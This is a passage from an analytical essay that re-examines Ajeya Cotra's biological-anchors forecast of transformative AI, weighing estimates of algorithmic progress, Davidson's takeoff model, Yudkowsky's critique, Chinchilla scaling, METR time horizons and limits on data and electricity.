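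Alexander blames the choice of task. In Astral Codex Ten he cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. AlexNet's performance was hard to reach by 2012 standards but soon became easy, and little was left to gain, while the most capable AI systems still had plenty of room to improve. The choice of task can't be the whole explanation, because an Epoch AI analysis mentioned by Hadshar also used image-recognition models and found a halving time of nine months. That analysis came out in December 2022, two years too late for Cotra to use.

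The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures, a guess by Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate of around threefold a year based on the prices of open models.

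Cotra's worry about benchmarks was reasonable. Developers train their models to score well on popular tests, and if those skills don't carry over to other work, the tests overstate progress. Her mistake was mainly to commit so firmly to a number she had barely researched. The model treats chip prices and algorithmic progress as single fixed values, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that this made it overconfident. It gave a chance of less than 10% to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. If she had entered a range that included threefold progress, her median might not have moved much, but the model would have given early dates a much higher probability.

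### Does anyone know how fast algorithms improve?

The estimate of three times a year is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Anson Ho, who led the study behind it, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With updated data, the 95% interval around his own estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is now about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. He cautioned that this guess could easily change.

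Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by picking a level of capability, finding models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fitting a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method on models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The method can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would exceed 200 million times in a year. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

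The more elaborate statistical models have the same difficulty, because they assume that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. They underestimate progress if the companies with the best algorithms also run the largest training runs, and overestimate it if those companies run smaller ones. Ho accepted Parker Whitfill's calculation that this bias could make the true growth rate as little as a ninth of the estimate in Ho's paper, and called it a potentially devastating rebuttal.

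Comparing models directly makes the worst case unlikely. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this and similar models, Ho calculated gains of two to five times a year. Anthropic's disclosure also supports this, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4 about a year earlier. Part of that gap may again be due to differences between companies.

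It is also unclear what these numbers measure. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, meaning how little computation developers need to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computation. But distillation can't reduce the computation needed for the first transformative model, because there is no better model to learn from, so catch-up rates are too high for Cotra's purposes.

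Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the second would be about a million times as efficient as the first, yet Ho saw nothing in their designs that could account for such a difference. He considers better data one plausible reason, since developers now filter their training text heavily, add synthetic examples and pay billions of dollars for material that targets the skills they want. The other is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. He thinks both matter but isn't sure that together they explain the full gain. Cotra's input includes gains from data, since she cared only about the total fall in training compute. But if much of that fall came from data, past progress in designing networks may be a poor guide to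 whether the gains will continue.

### Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

A more serious objection comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to find out which innovations made algorithms an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which together explained a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations described in the literature multiplied that by less than 10, so the total gain they could explain was less than 100 times.

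They then trained models of different sizes and found much of the missing gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as computation increases. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that comes from the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that growth in computation may be responsible for much of what looks like algorithmic progress.

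Cotra multiplied spending, chips and algorithms as if each could grow independently. But if efficiency gains get larger with scale, some of the measured threefold progress came from developers using five times as much computation each year, and that progress would slow if growth in computation slowed.

Using the average rate of algorithmic progress since 2012 for the years after 2020 also adds gains that Cotra had, in effect, already counted. Cotra estimated how much computation a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020, which included transformers, introduced in 2017. Their advantage over LSTMs, however large it becomes, can't lower that requirement.

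The experiments have a large weakness too. The researchers used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude, but a pattern that depends on scale may not hold that far beyond the tested range. They also didn't test gains from data or post-training. Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale.

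Even so, Cotra's rate was probably too slow. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply gains of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. In the medium-horizon calculation, that rate gives 2034, and the bottom of Ho's 80% range, two times a year, gives 2036. Both dates are later than 2032 but well before 2041. The size of the error is uncertain, but only the more extreme corrections would mean that Cotra's rate was too fast.

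Better measurements may become available. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), after OpenAI released its own. Loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, and unlike a benchmark score, it can't max out at 100%. If the companies also published the computation used for each point, outsiders could estimate efficiency at the frontier directly, though their estimates would still leave out gains from post-training.

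### Adding AI that speeds up its own research

Cotra assumes that the trends continue at the same pace whatever AI can do. In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI takeoff that removes this assumption. In the model, effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can perform, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. A task counts once it would be profitable to use AI for it and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Since some of these tasks are research, more capable AI speeds up the design of chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute further. Investors also spend more once they see how much money advanced AI could make.

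Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, that last step would take ten years without any help from AI. At 12 times a year, it would take less than four years. According to Astral Codex Ten, including AI's help in speeding up progress moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

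In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer inputs, from a starting estimate of about 2040 for full automation of the economy. He made two changes and also tested each one separately.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's first change was mostly to replace Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements of computation and algorithms. He still had to make some choices, because the model has no direct input for the rate of algorithmic progress. In the model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so he set research effort to grow 2.4 times a year, which yields the measured threefold annual gain in efficiency.

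The second change is mostly judgement. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He had some evidence for the 2.5%, including tests in which AI matched human researchers on tasks of a few hours, but he admitted that the figure was hard to ground. He put the effective compute of those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He kept Davidson's distance of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%, which nobody has measured, and arrived at 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, almost four orders of magnitude below the original estimate.

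Crox also built three scenarios by hand, in which growth in computation slows as training becomes more expensive. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario and in 2035 in the conservative one. The aggressive scenario, which has failed, assumed that AI could already do 10% of research tasks in 2024 and put full automation by the end of 2026. His headline date of 2030 is the average of the three dates.

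Putting Epoch AI's numbers alone into Davidson's model gives late 2034. Alexander presents 2030 as the result, but the further reduction of four to six years comes from Crox's estimate of what AI could already do, so the rerun is weaker evidence for 2030 than Alexander suggests. If one accepts the rest of the model, the rerun is fairly good evidence that faster growth takes about six years off the original date.

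The feedback is the hardest part of the model to check. Ho argues that such models overstate it because they attribute software progress to research effort, and sometimes to experiments, but not to growth in training compute. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a million automated researchers with the same chips would achieve less than the model predicts. But faster past progress implies that research effort is more productive. Weighing the two, he now thinks runaway software progress is less likely than he did before.

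Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up research is still limited. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the spring of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, but coding is only part of AI research. The evaluation group METR studied this question inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

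## Was the human brain a sound guide to how much computing is needed?

Faster algorithms explain much of why Cotra's median now looks late, but we can't tell from them whether she was right about how much computation TAI needs. Using her medium-horizon anchor, she estimated that it would take about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. She derived this figure from the brain, and critics attacked the derivation soon after the draft came out.

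### Do brains and computers use computation alike?

The best-known attack came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) staged an imaginary argument with several generations of forecasters. The first was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. One did in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

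Cotra's defenders could say that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain and forgot the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more fundamental. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that people take the comparison seriously only because they know so little about either. Forecasters need to know how much computation AGI takes at each level of human knowledge about AI, but the biological estimates only cover how much evolution needed without any such knowledge.

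Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. Ships in the example double in length every 18 years or so, which would make them big enough in 2052, with numbers chosen to match Cotra's median. Cotra answered that computation and knowledge can substitute for each other. Someone with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution, and every later insight reduces the computation needed, which her model counts as algorithmic progress.

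Karnofsky replied, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts had the right track record. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's. He thought computation had roughly this record, and computation has continued to predict progress well since 2021. But even if ability rises reliably with computation, that doesn't show how much computation is enough for TAI. Cotra used the brain to estimate that amount, and Karnofsky didn't defend that estimate in his reply.

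Yudkowsky also thought that using the brain as a guide overestimated the computing needed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel. A fast chip can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parallel hardware generally can't do the reverse. He concluded that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs less computation than a brain, whereas Cotra had assumed that an artificial model would need ten times more.

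Current models give some support to Yudkowsky here. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). At two FLOP per parameter and four or five tokens per subjective second, it runs at about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. That is a few times what Cotra assigned to her video-game player, whose "brain" was smaller than a mouse's, and about a thirty-thousandth of the 10¹⁶ she assumed for a transformative model. DeepSeek-V3 isn't transformative, but it writes essays and working programs, which the comparison with animals would not have led anyone to expect from a model this small. Its training may compensate for its size, since it reads far more text than any person could.

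### Would a new method arrive first?

Cotra's median forecast left researchers 30 years to find better methods than those of 2020, and Yudkowsky expected them to do so. He wrote that if AGI arrived in 2040, its makers would build it using a method that Open Philanthropy didn't know, not simply by training the same brain-sized network more efficiently.

He tested her steady rate of algorithmic progress against history and found two of its implications absurd. If the computation needed for a given result halves roughly every two years, a developer using only methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation. A developer using 2006 methods should also have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion.

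Several people who answered him online agreed that old methods can't just be scaled up, but denied that this ruins the forecast. In the replies that Astral Codex Ten collected, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm works well within a certain range of computation, and that a new algorithm helps a little within the old one's range but mainly by continuing to improve beyond it. Carl Shulman argued that researchers tend to find the new algorithm once they have enough computation to experiment with, so the pace of progress still depends on computation. Christiano's comparison of chess programs fits this. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but no practical amount of computation would bring the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015.

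Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a new method doesn't reduce the computing needed by a fixed factor, and also Shulman's point that much of the benefit appears only when computation grows.

Karnofsky had already put forward a different defence of the report shortly before Yudkowsky's essay. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that nobody was likely to build TAI through one giant run of blind trial and error. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data and gradually to become broader. The brute-force route mattered to him because by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute", with decades to solve whatever else was missing. He therefore treated the model as a source of limits on reasonable belief:

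| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

This works only if brute force would succeed given enough computation, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would plateau not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have.

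Language models kept improving past that point. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than either. But developers have also changed the training since then, so nobody has run exactly the experiment Yudkowsky described. As an example of a small advance that could throw off Cotra's calculations, he named mixture-of-experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. He didn't expect it to succeed, but many recent models use it, including DeepSeek-V3.

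Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm had appeared but that Yudkowsky's reasoning had held up. He had argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people who couldn't wait found another approach, and the first now looks more likely. He deserves credit for the direction of Cotra's error, but this doesn't vindicate his claim that her method was worthless, since most of the error in her date came from an input she could have changed.

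Yudkowsky's weakest argument was "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was close to that, at 32 years, but Moravec's forecast was 22 years away and Karnofsky's median was about 40. Matthew Barnett replied with a regression on past forecasts, which resembled the law only after he left out every prediction later than 2100.

### Moore's law and fixed inputs

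The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the whole model added little to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will be able to afford almost any training run, however wasteful.

Nostalgebraist tested how much the model's forecast depends on better chips. If chips never improve on those of 2020, the model still gives a 34% chance of TAI by 2100, because spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving. If chips become about 860 times better, the chance is 52%. If they become nearly ten million times better, as Cotra assumed, it is 78%. Better chips therefore account for a little over half of the probability by 2100, but they matter much less for the next decade. In an aside, nostalgebraist also questioned the forecast for algorithms, and that criticism proved more important.

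Hobbhahn's objection that fixed inputs made the model overconfident comes from *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), in which he reran the model with his own numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar point about uncertain inputs, while granting that Cotra's claims were modest and that she had tried out different values. Hobbhahn kept the fixed inputs but changed their values:

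| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms double in efficiency every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Model's computation compared with a brain's | 10 times | one-third | one-tenth |
| Weight on the short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 |
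| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

His second change, from ten times a brain to a third of one, makes the model 30 times smaller, which cuts training compute by a factor of about 500 in Cotra's formula. At her growth rates after 2025, developers would need more than six years to increase training compute by that factor.

By December 2023 Hobbhahn's own median was 2030 or earlier, and he thought even his aggressive version was too cautious. He had been right about algorithms but wrong to expect slower progress in chips because, he said, he had ignored the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI developers use. His shortest scenarios have not come true. In 2022 his aggressive version put about 15% on TAI becoming possible before 2025, and a year later he saw a substantial chance that AI could automate most jobs before 2026.

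### Did the evolution anchor leave out the world?

Cotra estimated the computation behind evolution by counting what went on in animals' nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that neurons respond to their surroundings, so anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate those surroundings, which in this case means a planet.

How much this adds depends on how detailed the simulated planet has to be. The ancestors in Cotra's estimate collectively perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Using 40% as much again to simulate the Earth's surface would barely change her total, and would provide about 10¹² FLOP per second for every square ten metres across, roughly what a good graphics card can do. But if simulating the surroundings of each of the 10²¹ worms in her estimate took a graphics card's worth of computing, the total would rise by about eight orders of magnitude. Cotra thought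 that environments needing little computing, such as text, mathematics or games, would probably be enough.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2024), tried to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take, but found it too hard. They instead calculated an upper limit from how much computation all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. This comes to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹. The limit is a useful check on her worm-based estimate, but it doesn't answer Sempere's objection. A simulation would have to compute processes such as rainfall, which happen in nature without any computation, so the energy that reached the Earth doesn't limit how much computation the simulation would need.

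The dispute has little effect on Cotra's median forecast. It weakens the case for Karnofsky's 2100 forecast slightly more, because he relied partly on developers being able to afford as much computation by then as evolution used.

### Have training runs passed the lifetime anchor?

The lifetime anchor is the only one we can test against existing models. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years but only a twentieth of the 10²⁸ FLOP that Cotra chose as the anchor's median.

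However, her requirements assume 2020 algorithms, and Grok 4 used 2025 ones. The table therefore converts Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into effective compute at several rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4's effective compute | Compared with lifetime median | Compared with short-horizon median (10³¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (Cotra, for these anchors) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | one-seventh | 1/7,000 |
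| 2 times | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 times | 1/600 |
| 3 times (standard estimate) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 12 times | 1/80 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess for all training) | 5 × 10³¹ | 5,000 times | 5 times |

At the standard rate, developers have exceeded the lifetime anchor's median by about a factor of ten, and TAI hasn't arrived. This is evidence against the anchor, but little evidence against the whole forecast. In Cotra's model, effective compute didn't reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ until about 2030, and there was only about an 8% chance that so little would be enough. Removing that 8% raises the median requirement by less than a factor of ten.

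A later estimate implies nearly the same thing. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* centred the requirement on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. On that estimate, Grok 4 would have had about a 7% chance of being enough. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10³² FLOP in 2023 equals about 3 × 10³³ in 2020, a tenth of Cotra's medium-horizon median.

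The failure also has two possible explanations. The anchor may have been too low because networks need far more experience than people do, as Cotra assumed when she raised it. Or the computation may be enough, but developers may lack the right data and practice tasks, which Karnofsky had warned could hold TAI back.

If Ho's figure of ten times a year is right for the whole period, Grok 4 has also passed the short-horizon median, and the evidence against Cotra's lower anchors is much stronger. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore affects this test as much as it affects her dates.

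### What did Chinchilla change?

Cotra's formula gives the amount of data a model of a given size needs. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a better estimate for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that developers had been training models that were too big on too little text. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion as computing increases, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

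To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times bigger and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

The new rule changes the total compute little for a model as large as Cotra's. Her 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more useful text than the public internet holds. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would take 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to the 10³¹ median of her short-horizon anchor.

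With Grok 4's budget, the Chinchilla rule recommends about two trillion parameters, a 150th of Cotra's number, and each tenfold increase in budget makes the best model only about three times bigger. Karnofsky had expected models of roughly the brain's size within a decade or so, but developers have little reason to build them that soon. The rule also makes the estimate of training compute depend more heavily on Cotra's guess about model size. A model ten times larger now takes 100 times as much computing to train, compared with about 60 times in her worked example. Hobbhahn's smaller model would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 1,000 instead of 500.

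The Chinchilla experiments don't help in choosing between her horizons. They trained language models, which get feedback on every token they predict, and did not test training on tasks where feedback takes hours.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers now follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve a problem and is rewarded if the answer is right. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the best models have learned this way to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The reward may come only after thousands of tokens, a delay that Cotra's effective horizon length was meant to describe.

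DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained from DeepSeek-V3, allows a rough comparison with Cotra's formula. Late in training, its answers averaged around 10,000 tokens, or more than half an hour of subjective time, which falls in Cotra's medium range. With her worked values, a model of this size would need at least several hundred billion attempts. DeepSeek reports about 10,400 rounds of training of 512 attempts each, or roughly five million attempts in total. R1-Zero therefore became very good at competition mathematics with at least 100,000 times fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

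The likely reason is that the model had already learned most of the skills it needed from text, one token at a time, and reinforcement learning only had to teach it to combine them. Cotra had listed this as one way around long horizons. The result favours her short horizon over her medium one, at least for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. Running a research programme may be different, because nobody knows for months whether a decision was good.

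Longer answers cause a separate problem for Cotra's model. She assumed that a transformative system would run at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so only the training run had to become affordable. But a system can solve problems in an hour of reasoning that it can't solve in a minute, so developers can now improve its performance with more compute either in training or each time it runs. TAI might therefore need a smaller training run than she expected but cost much more to run. Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. That may be right for her median, but training compute alone no longer determines what a system can do.

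### Two different horizons

METR also measures a "horizon", which people often treat as a test of Cotra's. The group gives AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's task time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. In the first paper on this measure, in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. The best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

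In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Going from 14.5 hours to one working month takes three and a half doublings, which would last until the spring of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or early 2028 if it doubles every seven. METR's first paper found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long.

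Cotra's effective horizon length is a property of training and can differ greatly from METR's task time horizon, which is a property of the finished model. GPT-4 learned mainly from feedback on each token, which gives it an effective horizon of less than a second, but METR put its task time horizon at about five minutes.

Astral Codex Ten confuses the length of tasks AI can do with the length of time before feedback in training when it says that METR has ruled out the "seconds" anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and isn't yet AGI. Cotra's short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that quick feedback would be enough to train TAI if the model were somewhat bigger than a brain, not that TAI needs only to do short tasks. Nobody has trained such a model. Assuming the standard rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4 was still about 80 times short of that anchor's median.

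METR's results are, if anything, mild evidence for the short horizon. Models that got most of their training from quick feedback have learned to do work that takes people hours. If learning long tasks required equally long feedback, these models should have stalled at tasks that take people minutes. The evidence is only mild because recent models were also trained with reinforcement learning on longer problems, and developers don't publish how much. The results provide almost no evidence about Cotra's long horizon, since no task in METR's set takes a person a year.

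### Good method or good luck?

With measured growth rates, Cotra's medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable around 2030, close to many current forecasts. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that her anchors were about right on average, but says it is unclear whether this was because of good method or luck.

The agreement with current forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters started from her report. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which her report was the second most common influence on people's dates for TAI, after their own reasoning. The compute requirement itself also hasn't been tested. At the standard rate of algorithmic progress, the medium-horizon median was still about 250,000 times Grok 4's effective compute.

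The known errors don't obviously cancel out. The lifetime anchor was too low, but it had only 5% of the weight. The surprising ability of small models and the small number of attempts that R1-Zero needed both suggest that Cotra's central requirement is too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Averaging kept her from relying on any one strange anchor, but it couldn't correct a mistake about model size shared by four of the six, because the three horizon anchors and the genome anchor all use her figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

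Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2025 and 2026, writing that his critique had been clearly correct but had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. He blamed Cotra less than the organisation, which had relied on her report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed that the report had been useless. Years earlier, he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced the inputs he thought were wrong, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

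Yudkowsky is right that the brain never determined the answer, since the choice of horizon alone changes it by six orders of magnitude. But Kokotajlo's experience is reasonable evidence against the charge that the exercise was empty. To use the spreadsheet, he had to state his beliefs about algorithms and training requirements separately, and he could then replace the numbers he disagreed with. Open Philanthropy could have done the same in 2021, and Cotra had told its staff which of her inputs she had researched least.

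## Did data, power or chip supply slow AI down?

Cotra's model caps both spending per training run and how much computation a dollar can buy. Within those limits, it assumes that developers can buy whatever chips, electricity and training data they need at the projected price. Cotra discussed whether data or training environments might run short, but her projections have no input for either.

No shortage kept the largest training run of 2025 below her forecast. Since then, shortages have raised prices and delayed some construction, and Epoch AI expects them to matter more towards 2030.

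### Is there enough data?

In Cotra's formula, a data point is a stretch of experience as long as the effective horizon. Her full model's median requirement was about 22 trillion data points, far fewer than a hand calculation from the central values gives. People read four or five tokens a second, so if each data point lasts one second, 22 trillion data points are about 100 trillion tokens.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 Epoch AI study of the limits on training runs, estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. That is enough for 22 trillion one-second data points, but not for 22 trillion data points of 32 seconds, the short-horizon anchor's median, which would take more than 3,000 trillion tokens. The amount of text hardly matters for the medium-horizon anchor, whose median is nine hours. The whole human population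 would need almost three years, day and night, to live through 22 trillion nine-hour tasks, so developers would have to generate nearly all of that experience by computer.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that between 2026 and 2032, training sets for ordinary language models would grow as large as the whole stock of public human text. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain", that is, train a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run.

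A rough calculation gives similar dates. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 40 trillion tokens. If training compute grows fivefold each year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold, and runs would use up the web's 500 trillion tokens in mid-2028. But much of that text is low quality. FineWeb, a public training set, leaves out about 85% of the text collected for it. If developers keep only a fifth of the web, the date moves to the second half of 2026. Some may therefore already have trained on all the good public text once. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies don't publish what they train on.

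The simplest way for developers to get round this is to reuse text. In Epoch AI's high-end scenario, models go over their data ten times. The size of the largest efficient training run grows with the square of the amount of data, so ten passes would allow a run 100 times larger if repeated text were as useful as fresh text, which is an optimistic assumption. Developers can also use pictures and video. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, these provide about as many tokens as all the text, though nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning.

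The most important response is synthetic data, examples that AI systems produce. It works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer keeps those that pass the tests. Reinforcement learning on such problems, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, needs little human text beyond the problems.

Epoch AI also estimated how much computation synthetic text might add to ordinary training. A model that reasons step by step, using ten times the usual computation per answer, writes about as well as a model trained with ten times the computation. Its output could therefore serve as training text for that bigger model. Producing the text would take about as much computation as the training itself, doubling the total. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would mean a delay of about five months. In 2024 this was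 speculative, since nobody had tried it at scale on a frontier model, and quality can degrade when models learn mainly from other models' output. But DeepMind had gone further with AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times more computation on simulated games than on training the network that learned from them.

So far, the limit on data has raised costs but has not visibly slowed overall progress. It has probably influenced which skills improved fastest. AI has most clearly beaten researchers' forecasts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that developers should be able to find enough data for much larger runs by combining synthetic data with images and video. That is convincing for the total volume of data, but less so for data on slow work such as running a research programme, which matters most for TAI.

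### How much electricity does a training run use?

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts (MW) and used at most 47 million kilowatt-hours over 72 days. At the 8.7 cents that American data centres pay per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost about $4 million, while the chips would have cost about $480 million at $30,000 each. Leaving out the price of electricity therefore did little harm to Cotra's forecast. Getting enough electricity to one site on time is harder than paying for it.

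The power drawn by the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year and now exceeds 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. It has grown more slowly than training compute because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. For 2030, Epoch AI considered a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as large as Llama's. It assumed that chips would be four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). A later forecast by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute gives a range of 4 to 16 GW. New York City uses 5.7 GW on average, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*.

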